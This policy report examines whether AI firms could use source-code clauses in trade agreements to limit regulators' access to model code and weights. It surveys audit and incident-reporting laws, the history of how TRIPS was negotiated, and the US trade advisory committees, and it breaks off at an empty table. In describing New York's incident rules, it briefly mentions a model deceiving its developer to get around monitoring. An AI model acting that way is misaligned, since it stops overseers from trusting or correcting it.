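# How technology firms could write international rules that limit AI safety oversight

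## What AI regulators need to see and how a treaty can stop them asking

A trade agreement is a treaty in which governments promise each other's companies certain terms for doing business in their markets. Older agreements dealt mostly with tariffs and quotas, but many recent ones have a chapter on digital trade. Some of those chapters contain a source-code clause, which bars governments from requiring access to a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling or using its software. Negotiators introduced these clauses because some governments were making foreign firms hand over proprietary technology to enter their markets.

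The first such clauses came before most AI regulation. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a brief on Britain's options, lists clauses in the Pacific trade agreement CPTPP, the EU–UK trade agreement and British deals with Australia, Singapore and Ukraine. It also warns that nobody could yet determine how much a developer would have to disclose for an audit of a large AI model to be effective. This raises the concern that AI developers could use trade agreements to make secrecy an international rule before regulators have settled what they need to see. How realistic that is depends on what regulators ask for, what the clauses cover and how firmly a treaty binds a government.

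### Code, algorithm, weights and trade secrets

Suppose a bank uses a small program to decide on loans. The program takes three facts about an applicant (income, debts and years at the current address), multiplies each by a number, adds the results and approves the loan if the total is above 15. That procedure is the algorithm. The source code is the same procedure written by a programmer in a programming language, perhaps in ten lines. The weights are the three multipliers. A computer, rather than a programmer, set them by training, which here means adjusting them until the program's answers matched the bank's records of who had repaid past loans.

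Suppose training sets the weights at 0.5 points for each thousand dollars of income, −1 for each thousand dollars of debt, and 3 for each year at the current address. An applicant who earns $60,000, owes $20,000 and has lived in the same place for two years scores 30 − 20 + 6 = 16 and gets the loan. Someone with identical finances who moved last month scores 10 and does not. An inspector who read only the source code would learn that time at an address counts. The inspector would need the weights to see that each year counts as much as $6,000 of income, and the training data, in this case the old loan records, to find out why.

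A large language model has the same parts in very different proportions. The code that runs it is fairly short and much of the method is in published papers, while the weights number in the billions or more and hold nearly everything the model has learned. The weights are far harder to read than three multipliers, but experts who have them can run the model themselves, watch its internal calculations, and alter it to see what changes.

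A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects because its holder keeps it confidential. This legal category can include several kinds of technical information. The bank's weights, code and loan records could all qualify, but the weighted sum could not, because it is in statistics textbooks. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, already requires members to protect trade secrets against unfair commercial use, and owners can enforce that protection under national law. A source-code clause also limits what the government itself may demand.

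Treaty vocabulary fits these distinctions badly. In the UK–Ukraine agreement, a footnote extends "source code" to an algorithm embedded in the code, but not to the same algorithm in another form, such as prose. A regulator could therefore presumably make the bank explain its method in a memo even where it could not demand the file. The agreement does not define "source code", and computer scientists told Jones and colleagues that their field has no settled definition either. Jones and colleagues conclude that the term might reasonably cover training data, machine-learning models and application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which outside software sends a system requests. Including APIs seems a stretch, because using one does not involve reading the code behind it. Model weights are a harder case, because no programmer wrote them as instructions, yet they determine much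 of what the system does, as instructions do in ordinary software.

### What overseers ask for, from least to most intrusive

Of the disclosures regulators need, a published safety plan reveals the least confidential information. California enacted SB 53, the first of three similar state laws, on September 29, 2025, according to AGORA's policy database entry *California SB 53* (2025). The law's publication rules, in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, require a large developer to post a framework on its website describing how it checks whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does about the risk and how it secures unreleased model weights. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new model. It may redact trade secrets if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. The law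 forbids materially false statements, but readers have only the company's own account to rely on.

Regulators can use incident reports to learn about events that a company might prefer to keep to itself. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The report needs only a date, the reason the event qualifies and a plain description. However, the New York office that receives it may add reporting requirements by regulation,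 without a new statute.

In black-box testing, outside evaluators send requests to a model through an ordinary interface and study the answers, with no other access. Someone testing the bank's program this way could submit thousands of invented applicants and work out the penalty for moving house without seeing the program's weights. With a large model, the same approach covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Developers have mostly offered such testing voluntarily. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early model versions before release, a practice the company says began with GPT-4.

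Some outside evaluators got considerably more than this in 2026. The evaluation nonprofit METR studied AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company let METR examine its most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before they answer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a separate check on an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. The companies gave all of this access voluntarily, so source-code clauses don't restrict it, but the companies can withdraw it.

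Independent audit requirements make some of that access mandatory. Illinois became the first state to require an audit when its governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's memo *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published, but the company can insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no notes. The state receives a redacted copy of the final report. The auditor checks whether the company followed the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, not whether the model is safe.

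European law goes furthest, with separate powers for two groups of systems. One group is "high-risk" AI, which includes credit scoring. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, gives national authorities full access to the documentation and training data of these systems. They get source code only if they need it to judge whether a system meets the legal requirements, and only after testing and document checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

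The other group is general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. *Article 92* lets the European Commission evaluate these through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can do so when a developer's answers to its questions leave compliance unclear, or to investigate risks on a European scale. The detailed rules followed in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Under these rules, the Commission can request the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and the ability to change the model's internal state while it runs, up to everything the company's own employees can reach. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did. This list of what the Commission can request has narrowed the uncertainty that Jones and colleagues described in 2024, at least in Europe.

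The timing of a regulator's access matters as well as its depth. Advance access means access a regulator can demand before a product is released or before anyone suspects a breach. Without it, Jones and colleagues point out, enforcement tends to begin after the harm. A source-code clause should hardly affect a published framework or an incident report, since neither need contain any code. It is likely to conflict with more intrusive forms of access, above all advance access to code and, if "source code" is read to include them, to model weights.

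### How a trade agreement binds a government

A government that ratifies a trade agreement makes binding promises to the other parties, and under the general law of treaties it cannot use its own legislation to justify breaking them. If it passes a law that another party considers a breach, that party can ask for consultations and then, under most modern agreements, for a panel of arbitrators. The panel cannot strike the law down, but it can rule that the law breaks the agreement. If the losing government keeps the law anyway, the winner may withdraw trade benefits of similar value, usually by raising tariffs. It will often choose products whose makers have political influence in the losing country. Farmers could therefore face tariffs on their exports because of their country's AI rules.

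Jones and colleagues note that the owner of source code cannot normally invoke a treaty's source-code clause. A developer that objects to a foreign regulator's demand therefore has to persuade its own government to bring a case. The clause may help the developer even without a case, because a regulator that fears a dispute may drop or weaken a rule in advance, which trade scholars call regulatory chill.

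Undoing a treaty commitment is much harder than undoing a statute. New York's legislature passed one version of the RAISE Act in 2025, then replaced its text in March 2026, before the law had taken effect. Amending a trade agreement requires the consent of the other parties, and a country that cannot get it must usually choose between keeping the article and leaving the whole agreement. Any member of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that has been in force since 2020, can leave on six months' notice, but its exporters would lose their tariff preferences when it gave up the source-code clause. Countries that join an agreement later also take on its old wording. Britain recently joined the CPTPP, whose source-code clause was drafted roughly a decade ago, long before AI audits were a policy priority. Governments do renegotiate commitments, and sometimes they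 break them and accept the consequences.

Trade agreements can also apply to laws that a national government did not write. Under international trade rules, the United States is responsible for its states' laws. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel ruled for India in a case about renewable-energy incentives in several US states, and the two national governments settled the dispute in 2023. Under the federal statute that put the USMCA into US law, however, only the federal government can ask a court to strike down a state law for conflicting with the agreement, so a Canadian AI company could not sue Illinois on that ground.

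Source-code clauses protect only companies based in the other countries in the agreement, so Illinois could demand code from OpenAI or Anthropic, both American, without breaching the USMCA's clause. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, which includes foreign firms. A legislature that had to exempt a Canadian developer would probably hesitate to hold American ones to a stricter rule. That pressure is indirect, though, and American AI companies benefit from a source-code clause mainly because it stops other governments from demanding their code.

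### Five links that must all hold

AI developers can lock in secrecy through trade agreements only if five things happen: the firms agree on a demand, their government adopts it, other governments accept it, the resulting text restrains regulators, and the restraint lasts. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the rest. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, all five would happen only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). They are probably not independent, because a government whose market is large enough to make it worth lobbying also has the leverage to get other governments to accept the demand. Still, the calculation is a reason to be cautious about any argument that goes straight from a lobbying letter to a weakened regulator.

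Technology firms may not all want the same rules. A company that publishes its model weights has less to keep secret than one that sells access to a closed model, and smaller rivals may want regulators to open up the leaders' systems. Lobbying filings are the most direct evidence of what firms want, though a filing may name a topic without giving the company's position on it. TRIPS is a useful comparison because companies from several industries did agree on a common demand.

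Written records can help show whether a government took up a demand. In the United States, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) negotiates trade agreements and must by law consult trade advisory committees, whose members are outside advisers drawn mostly from business. The committees' records can show what advisers asked for and when. A close match between a company's proposal and the wording of a later treaty would be stronger evidence than a list of meetings, though officials might already have wanted the same thing. Governments also change their positions, as the United States did in October 2023 when it withdrew its support for source-code clauses on the ground that it needed room to regulate.

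Data on how the clauses have spread from one agreement to the next indicate how far other governments accept them. The number of agreements may overstate their support, because a country may sign a digital chapter it dislikes in return for lower tariffs on its goods.

Whether a treaty restrains regulators depends first on its text. Many source-code clauses contain a regulatory access exception, which lets a regulator or court obtain code in stated circumstances. Comparing the exception's wording with a real power, such as the Commission's, is a useful test. But the text alone does not determine what regulators do, because a cautious ministry may hold back from a rule that the exception would allow, and a bold one may adopt a rule that the clause forbids. Observed changes in regulation are better evidence of a treaty's effect, if the record shows that officials changed a rule because of a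 trade commitment.

Source-code clauses are recent, so it is too early to know how long their restraints will last. The longest comparison is the three decades since TRIPS. The other evidence comes from cases in which a counter-coalition (an alliance of governments, legislators, campaigners or rival firms) blocked or reversed a rule that business had sought, and from cases in which a published draft gave opponents the chance to act before governments signed.

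## How US companies put intellectual property into world trade law

TRIPS is a well-documented case of companies getting a rule they wanted into a treaty that binds most of the world. When their campaign began, around 1980, governments negotiated patent and copyright rules at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. They held trade talks separately, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covered trade in goods and hardly touched patents. TRIPS joined the two in 1995 by requiring members of the new World Trade Organization to protect patents, copyright and trade secrets to a set standard. If a country did not, other members could retaliate against its exports.

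Much of what outsiders know about the campaign comes from two research projects. Drahos and John Braithwaite relied on interviews for *Information Feudalism* (2002). They had interviewed more than 500 insiders for an earlier book on business regulation, and they conducted more interviews as late as 2001. A former US trade negotiator told them that fewer than 50 people were responsible for TRIPS, and they think they interviewed about half of them. Interviews can reveal conversations that nobody wrote down. But the 500 interviews covered many kinds of regulation besides patents, the book leaves many interviewees unnamed, and lobbyists have good reason to exaggerate what lobbying achieved.

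In *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy*, Sell (2010) traced the American decisions statute by statute and committee by committee to see how each change made the next one possible. Sell takes some important scenes from Drahos and Braithwaite, so agreement between the two accounts is not always independent confirmation.

### A drug company looks for a new forum

Pfizer expanded into developing countries in the 1950s, when few of them could copy its drugs. India later rewrote its patent law to allow patents of five to seven years on processes for making drugs, but not on the drugs themselves. Indian manufacturers therefore competed to find cheaper processes. A doctor who had worked in Nepal found that Indian drugs sold there were as effective as their British equivalents and cost a tenth to a twentieth as much.

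Developing countries never accounted for much more than 10–12% of Pfizer's sales. Edmund Pratt, its chief executive from 1972 to 1991, said the losses there did not dramatically affect the company's overall results. Pfizer worried more about the future, because it had invested for the long term in populous markets such as India, and Indian firms had begun to export.

Pfizer first sought stricter patent rules through the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), but failed. Developing countries wanted looser rules and could outvote the United States there. Talks on revising the main patent treaty, the Paris Convention of 1883, opened in 1980 and had failed by 1985. In July 1982, the *New York Times* published an article under the name of Pfizer International's chairman that accused Brazil, India, Canada and several other governments of stealing American inventions. Pfizer's staff had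 hesitated to attack countries that were also customers, but the article drew support from businesses and from within the US government.

Pratt also had a formal way to influence trade policy. In 1974, Congress had created the Advisory Committee for Trade Negotiations, a predecessor of today's trade advisory committees. Sell traces it to President Nixon's wish for a counterweight to the labor unions, a motive unrelated to patents. Pratt joined the committee in 1979 and became its chairman in 1981. That year, on the committee's recommendation, USTR created a senior post for investment, whose holder also handled intellectual property.

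John Opel, the chairman of IBM, led the committee's task force on intellectual property. IBM wanted copyright protection for software and had hired an economist, Jacques Gorlin, to work out how trade policy could deliver it. Gorlin then also became a consultant to the advisory committee, and many of the ideas in his IBM paper reappeared in its work program. In the long term, the task force wanted the next round of GATT talks to produce an intellectual property code with a way to enforce it. In the meantime, it wanted the government to press countries one at a time and threaten their exports if they refused.

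### Access to the American market as a lever

The film industry did much to turn that threat into law. In 1983 its trade association got a clause on intellectual property into a statute that gave Caribbean countries trade benefits. A year later Congress put similar language into two much broader programs.

The Generalized System of Preferences let about 3,000 products from 140 developing countries and territories into the United States duty-free. From 1984, the president had to consider how well a country protected American intellectual property before granting or renewing these benefits. Drahos reports that Mexico lost $50 million in preferences in 1987, Thailand $165 million in 1989 and India $80 million in 1992.

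Section 301 of the US Trade Act allows the government to investigate a foreign practice and retaliate with tariffs. After 1984 it covered inadequate protection of intellectual property, even where the country had broken no international agreement. The US Trade Representative opened a case against South Korea in November 1985 and reached a settlement by July 1986 that became a model for later negotiations.

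Brazil resisted for longer. In July 1987, USTR began investigating Brazil's lack of patents on medicines. In October 1988, less than two months before ministers met to review progress in the GATT talks, President Reagan authorized extra duties on Brazilian paper products, drugs and consumer electronics. The duties ended in July 1990, after Brazil's president announced that he would seek the legislation the United States wanted. That year a Brazilian negotiator told an Indian colleague, "I am only here to observe."

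In 1988, Congress had also created a procedure called Special 301, which requires USTR to list each year the countries with the worst records on intellectual property. Ten developing countries had been resisting an intellectual property code in the GATT, and five of them were on the first list. The statute also counted a country's lack of progress in multilateral talks against it, so opposing the American proposal in Geneva could itself bring a country closer to sanctions.

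Sell argues that each new power USTR gained attracted more firms to it, and that these firms then asked Congress to give it further powers. Sell rejects the view that companies were simply giving the government orders, and in one episode officials lobbied companies. The film, music and book industries did not want a GATT agreement at first, because section 301 was already working for them and they feared that negotiators would bargain their interests away. USTR held a series of bad-tempered meetings to change their minds, and they agreed to back the treaty only if the government kept section 301 as well.

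### Thirteen companies and a hundred-page draft

By early 1986 the US trade representative, Clayton Yeutter, wanted an intellectual property agreement but couldn't interest the other large trading powers. He told Pratt and Opel that Europe, Japan and Canada were under no pressure from their own industries, and asked whether the two men could create some. Ministers were due to launch the new round of talks in Punta del Este, Uruguay, that September. In March Pratt and Opel founded the Intellectual Property Committee (IPC), a small group of large companies whose chief executives could telephone their counterparts abroad.

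Accounts differ on how many companies founded the Intellectual Property Committee, but thirteen is the better-supported figure. Drahos lists four drug companies (Pfizer, Merck, Bristol-Myers and Johnson & Johnson), three chemical companies (Monsanto, DuPont and FMC), two computer companies (IBM and Hewlett-Packard), three manufacturers (General Motors, General Electric and Rockwell International) and the entertainment company Warner Communications. Sell's 2010 article has the same thirteen, though Sell may have taken the list from Drahos and Braithwaite. Sell's earlier book, *Private Power, Public Law* (2003), gives the number as twelve, but a footnote naming the 1986 members has only eleven. The footnote omits FMC, Rockwell and Warner, and includes CBS, which is missing from the longer list, possibly because membership changed early on. Pratt's own account, in *Intellectual Property Rights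 and International Trade*, refers to "more than a dozen companies", which fits thirteen better than twelve.

IPC delegations visited Europe in June 1986 and Japan in August. Business leaders in both places began to press their governments, and intellectual property made it onto the agenda at Punta del Este, where Pratt headed the US delegation's private-sector advisers. Ministers agreed on a thin mandate that covered "trade-related aspects" of intellectual property and allowed negotiators to draw up new rules "as appropriate". Several governments thought they had agreed to little more than talks about counterfeit goods. In February 1987 the European Commission was still giving priority to counterfeiting and piracy. That May the European employers' federation, UNICE, called this approach too narrow, and within months European negotiators had adopted the wider approach.

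Yeutter then asked the companies for specific proposals. The IPC spent almost two years writing them with UNICE and the Japanese business federation Keidanren. *Basic Framework of GATT Provisions on Intellectual Property*, published in June 1988, ran to nearly a hundred pages. It presented the proposals as fundamental principles, but many countries did not follow them. One principle was that patents should be available for all products and processes in every field. A WIPO survey from the same year found that 49 of the 98 members of the Paris Convention granted no patents on pharmaceutical products.

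The companies' draft visibly influenced the American position. The United States had submitted a proposal to the GATT in October 1987 that Drahos describes as sparse on detail. It submitted a revised version in October 1988, four months after the companies' draft appeared. The revision had a similar structure to the companies' draft, used the same wording in places, and added the detail on enforcement that the first proposal had lacked. Comparing the US texts from before and after the draft gives considerably better evidence of influence than a record of meetings would. It doesn't prove that business overcame official reluctance, since the government had commissioned the draft.

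The final treaty bound every member, which went further than the companies had planned. Their draft assumed an optional code that interested countries would sign first and others might join later. Lars Anell, the Swedish diplomat who chaired the negotiating group, encouraged governments to aim for an agreement that covered all members.

### What developing countries got in return

India and Brazil led the ten governments that argued, after Punta del Este, that WIPO and not the GATT should set intellectual property standards. In April 1989 they accepted that the talks would cover standards of protection and dispute settlement. *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (Correa, 2025) says developing countries agreed to negotiate after rich countries made clear that they would otherwise make no concessions on agriculture and textiles. These were the two sectors in which developing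 countries most wanted to export more.

The structure of the round made such a trade possible. Negotiators worked in more than a dozen groups, but nothing was final until everything was agreed, and governments had to accept or reject the whole package. A country might therefore accept losses on patents in return for gains on textiles. Rich countries agreed to phase out their textile quotas over ten years and to begin cutting farm subsidies. The Corner House's *Political Organising Behind TRIPS* (2023), a campaign group's briefing that draws on Drahos and Braithwaite's book, argues that the agriculture agreement gave developing countries nothing like the benefits TRIPS gave the United States and Europe. It also notes that nationals of developing countries held about 1% of the world's patents in the 1970s. The promised gains in farm trade were also less certain than the new patent obligations,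 which were written into the treaty.

Developing countries had little control over the drafting. They submitted only 19 of the 97 working documents that the negotiating group received between 1987 and 1990. Much of the work took place in smaller meetings, which began with the United States and Europe, then added Japan and Canada, and only later included a selection of developing countries. Drahos's list of the developing countries that regularly took part in those later meetings includes no state from sub-Saharan Africa. Few delegations could match the expertise of the US negotiators, who brought specialists in each field and had industry advisers in the corridor or sometimes in the room.

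In December 1991 the head of the GATT, Arthur Dunkel, put forward a draft of the whole package. *Update on International Negotiations on Intellectual Property Rights* (Gorlin, 1993), written while Gorlin was still working for the IPC, reports that Anell and the GATT's staff had supplied the text on points where governments could not agree. The film and drug industries complained loudly about the draft. American companies wanted poorer countries to comply within two years and wanted protection for medicines whose patent applications were already pending, but they got neither. According to Gorlin, the draft gave developing countries five years to apply the agreement and ten before they had to grant patents on medicines, while the poorest countries had eleven years or more.

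A single industry could still change the draft late in the negotiations. The draft allowed governments to issue compulsory licenses, which let someone use a patented invention without its owner's consent in return for payment. The chipmaker Intel feared that foreign rivals would obtain its designs this way. On December 8, 1993, a week before the US government's negotiating authority ran out, Intel's chief executive raised this with the US trade representative. Intel then threatened to oppose the entire agreement. Within days, the negotiators had narrowed the grounds for compulsory licenses on semiconductor technology. Governments signed the treaty in April 1994.

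### Bargaining or coercion

Drahos and Braithwaite think the negotiation failed every reasonable test of fairness. Many affected countries were absent from the decisive meetings, many did not understand what they were signing, and the United States was threatening several of them with sanctions. Sell explains the effect of the threats by looking at what each side would be left with if the talks failed. In 1986, India and Brazil believed they could fall back on WIPO, where they could block stronger rules. By the late 1980s, the alternative was US pressure under Special 301. A multilateral treaty with neutral arbitration looked better than facing the United States alone, so they accepted one. The treaty did not protect them for long, because the United States kept seeking stricter bilateral deals after TRIPS was complete.

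People who took part in the negotiations tend to describe them differently. Jayashree Watal, who represented India in 1989 and 1990, stresses that countries did bargain over the text and that developing countries won flexibilities they could use later. Cottier, in *Working together towards TRIPS*, points out that the talks built on a large body of existing national and international law, some of it a century old. That would make the companies' draft less new than the coercion account suggests. Negotiators have an interest in presenting their work as more than a surrender, but Watal also acknowledges that the early stage went badly, and calls the April 1989 text "a significant victory" for the United States and its supporters.

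The two accounts mostly concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Threats largely settled whether there would be an agreement. Its terms were more open to negotiation, and Drahos and Braithwaite's own evidence supports Watal on this point. The United States wanted to prohibit compulsory licenses except in listed cases. India drafted language that permitted them if a government met certain conditions, and the final treaty took that approach. The Doha Declaration of 2001 confirmed that governments could use compulsory licenses to obtain medicines.

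India's text survived because the European Community supported it, partly in retaliation for American pressure over farm trade. Governments kept the right to refuse patents on plants and animals because European law already restricted such patents and Canada had its own objections. An American negotiator told Drahos and Braithwaite that TRIPS was weakest, from the US point of view, where Europe and the United States had failed to agree. It seems that developing countries rarely won a point unless a large market was on their side.

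### Article 39 and what regulators may see

TRIPS also protects trade secrets, which it calls "undisclosed information". Gorlin described the 1991 draft as the first international instrument to do so. Under Article 39, information qualifies if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The holder must be able to stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing it "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices", for example by bribing an employee or breaking a confidentiality agreement.

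The weights of a closed AI model would probably meet all three conditions, while published weights would not. But this part of the article is aimed at dishonest competitors. A regulator that demands information under a public law is not engaged in a commercial practice, so the rule is hard to read as a bar on inspection.

The article's third paragraph deals with regulators directly, but only for medicines and farm chemicals that contain new chemical entities. Before approving a new heart drug, for example, a government can require the company to hand over unpublished trial results, and the government's experts can read all of them. If producing the data took considerable effort, the government must protect them against "unfair commercial use". It must also keep them confidential unless disclosure is "necessary to protect the public" or it has taken steps to make sure that nobody can use them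 unfairly. If the trials showed that the drug caused strokes, the regulator could presumably publish the results that doctors needed, but the treaty does not define "necessary", so a cautious agency might still hesitate.

Governments have argued about "unfair commercial use" ever since. Drug companies say the phrase bars regulators from relying on their trial data to approve a cheaper copy. Many developing countries think a regulator may rely on the data, provided it does not pass the data to the copy's maker. A 1990 draft included bracketed text that would have barred this reliance, generally for at least five years. The final text left this out, which favors the developing countries' reading.

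Article 39 lets a regulator see a company's secret before the product goes on sale, then limits what the regulator may pass on. A source-code clause restricts oversight at an earlier step, by limiting the regulator's power to demand the code. Drug companies may have accepted Article 39 because they had little choice. By the 1980s they had been submitting trial data to national agencies for decades, and no trade negotiator was going to abolish drug approval. AI developers face regulators whose powers are new or still under discussion, so they could ask for stronger limits on regulators.

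### How far the comparison with AI goes

Scholars study TRIPS because the companies won, so it is a poor guide to how often such campaigns succeed. Sell's 2003 book compares it with other negotiations in the same round, which involved the same governments and many of the same firms. Business did very well on intellectual property and financial services, but the general agreement on services and the one on investment disappointed it. Pfizer had led the push on both investment and patents, so money and access alone cannot explain the difference. In 1994 people told Drahos and Braithwaite that a broader investment treaty would be a mere mopping-up exercise, but governments never concluded it.

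Sell attributes part of the difference to how the companies organized. In both successes, they bypassed their usual trade associations and formed small groups. The IPC also had advantages that AI developers may lack. According to Sell, it faced no organized opposition inside the United States during the talks, whereas AI companies already face state legislatures that have passed disclosure laws. The IPC's members wanted different things, such as patents for Pfizer and software copyright for IBM, but one treaty could satisfy most of them. A secrecy rule would be unlikely to satisfy both open and closed AI developers.

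In other respects, a source-code clause is easier to ask for than TRIPS was. TRIPS required poor countries to build patent offices, train judges and pay more for medicines, and their governments could foresee at least some of those costs. A promise not to demand source code requires no new office or budget, and it causes a problem only if a regulator later needs the code.

The timing also differs, because TRIPS mostly took rules that rich countries already had and imposed them on countries that had deliberately chosen others, while the worry about AI is that companies will fix a rule before anyone has chosen. The closest parallel within TRIPS is software. In the early 1980s it was unclear whether copyright was the right way to protect computer programs. Experts doubted that a term of the author's life plus fifty years suited something so close to a machine, and Japan was considering a special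 law instead. American trade officials pressed Japan to drop that plan in 1984, and it did. By 1988 WIPO counted only 20 countries that protected software by copyright, about half of them as a result of US trade pressure, according to Drahos. In 1994 TRIPS required every member to protect software by copyright, and it still does. A small number of companies, backed by the US government, had settled the question while most of the world was undecided. The parallel is limited to timing, because copyright in a program does not stop a government from reading it.

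## Who advises US trade negotiators and what the advisers see

The advisory committee that Pfizer's Edmund Pratt chaired in the 1980s still exists and heads a system of committees with several hundred members. Section 135 of the Trade Act of 1974 requires the president to seek advice from business and other outside groups before entering a trade agreement and, as far as possible, before talks begin. An AI developer can send its views to USTR without joining a committee, but committee members also receive confidential information about the negotiations, sometimes including draft text that negotiators can still change.

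The most thorough outside study of the system is *International Trade* (2002), by Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO). The GAO conducted 168 interviews and received 515 usable survey responses from committee members and their staff. Officials have since reorganized the committees and rewritten their charters, so the study's figures may not hold today.

### From the president's committee to the industry committees

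The Advisory Committee for Trade Policy and Negotiations is the top advisory committee and has up to 45 members. The president appoints them on USTR's recommendation, and they must include people from labor, consumer and environmental groups as well as industry. Below it are policy committees on broad subjects. *Members Sought for Four Trade Advisory Committees*, from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists those for Africa, the environment, and state and local governments, and there is another for labor. USTR appoints the policy committees' members after consulting the relevant departments.

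In 2002 most advisers sat on the lowest level of committees, which covered particular industries or technical subjects. These are now called Industry Trade Advisory Committees, or ITACs. The Commerce Department and USTR run them jointly, and the heads of the two agencies appoint the members. USTR's *Notice of Continuation and Request for Applications* (2026) lists fifteen ITACs for the term ending in 2030, plus a committee of their chairs.

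Three of the fifteen industry trade advisory committees matter most for AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Charter of the Industry Trade Advisory Committee on Digital Economy* makes that committee, ITAC 6, responsible for information technology, electronic commerce and digital products, which would include source-code clauses. The *Charter of the Industry Trade Advisory Committee on Intellectual Property Rights* covers ITAC 14, whose field includes trade secrets. Both charters date from July 16, 2026.

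ITAC 15 deals with standards and technical trade barriers. A rule that a product must pass a test before sale can count as a technical barrier, so a law requiring safety tests for AI models might come up there. When USTR works on standards, a separate provision, *Consultations with representatives of domestic interests*, requires it to seek advice from the committees that represent the affected interests but only permits it to consult state agencies. A standards agreement might affect the AI laws of California or Illinois, but their regulators would have no right to be consulted under this provision unless USTR decided that the committee for state and local governments had an interest.

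### Who can get a seat

Each industry committee may have up to 50 members. According to USTR, applicants must be US citizens and may not be full-time government employees or registered agents of a foreign power. They must also have a sponsor, which can be a company that trades internationally or an organization with an interest in trade. Members are unpaid and cover their own travel. Officials choose members based on their expertise, their ability to contribute to the "America First Trade Policy", and the need to balance industries, viewpoints, regions and company sizes.

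OpenAI and Anthropic could presumably sponsor an applicant easily. Americans must control the sponsoring company, so the French developer Mistral could not sponsor one, even through an American subsidiary. Unions and nongovernmental organizations are eligible if they trade internationally or represent members that do. Officials can relax this requirement for a group whose members have "a demonstrated interest in international trade" if they decide that a committee needs such a group. A nonprofit that tests AI models and has no members would struggle to meet any of these conditions, unless its work for foreign clients counted as trade.

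Under their charters, advisory committee members present "the views and interests" of a US company or organization. The charters therefore don't class them as special government employees, who are subject to conflict-of-interest rules. An AI company's representative who argues for the company's commercial interests is doing the job described in the charter.

The government controls the committees' meetings. Members elect their own chair, but a federal official approves every agenda, attends every meeting and can end one early. These standard terms appear in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *ITAC 11 Charter* for the steel industry and its *ITAC 04 Charter 2026–2030* (2026) for consumer goods. The department expects each of these two committees to cost $54,205 a year, nearly all of it for about a third of one employee's time.

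### Reading rooms and closed meetings

The Trade Act requires officials to keep the advisory committees informed of significant developments and of the negotiating positions of the United States and the other countries. Members may accompany a delegation abroad as advisers but may not speak for the United States. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and pass a background check.

In 2002, GAO found that advisory committee members often received negotiating objectives or draft agreements for comment. The government kept these papers in secure reading rooms in Washington, which was inconvenient for the half of the members who lived elsewhere. During trade talks with Chile, officials put the draft agreement in a reading room just before a holiday, and members of one industry committee complained that they had no chance to read it. Eight to ten of them, mostly lawyers, then went through the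 text line by line and gave USTR many changes, which US negotiators proposed to Chile. A Commerce official described this to GAO and said the Chile agreement would set a precedent for later ones. The audit does not identify the changes or record how many Chile accepted.

Federal advisory committees must normally meet in public and release their papers. The Trade Act lifts these requirements when an official finds that openness would "seriously compromise" the government's trade policy or bargaining position. About 80% of the committees' meetings between 1999 and 2001 were closed. For the industry committees, officials wrote classified minutes and a public summary. Even a member of the environment committee with a security clearance described the workings of the president's committee as "essentially hidden from view", in testimony posted by the Center for Policy Analysis on Trade and Health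 (CPATH).

Members must also write reports, which give outsiders a better view of their advice. Each affected committee has 30 days to submit its report after the president notifies Congress of plans to enter an agreement. An industry committee must give its opinion on whether the agreement provides "equity and reciprocity" in its sector. Negotiators have usually settled the text by then, so a report is better evidence of what members thought of the result than of what they had asked for.

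The reporting requirement applies only to agreements made under a special authority that Congress grants the president for limited periods, with the promise of a quick vote. That authority lapsed in 1994, and the reports stopped until Congress renewed it in 2002. The 2015 grant expired in 2021. The bilateral tariff deals that the United States has signed since 2025, called reciprocal trade agreements, therefore seem to fall outside the requirement, even though they contain digital commitments.

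### Who has held the seats

The government has started to fill the seats for the current term. The trade news site MarineLink carried one company's announcement that its chief executive had joined the small business committee on July 16, 2026. However, no list of current members has been found for the digital, intellectual property or standards committees. The International Trade Administration's *Industry Trade Advisory Center*, the Commerce Department's page about the system, mentions "over 300 industry executives" without naming them. USTR's *Trade and Environment Policy Advisory Committee (TEPAC)* does name the environment committee's 2026 members, who include people from Humane Society International and the Steel Manufacturers Association.

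The law professor Steve Charnovitz described a similar gap in *USTR Advisory Groups Need To Be Improved* (2009). He pointed out that USTR's website did not show who sat on the industry committees, which made it impossible to judge their expertise or balance.

*USTR's Advisory Committee on Intellectual Property Rights* (Scherer, 2004) lists all fifteen members of the intellectual property committee in 2004. They are sorted below by the organization each represented.

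| Type of organization | Members | Organizations |
|---|---|---|
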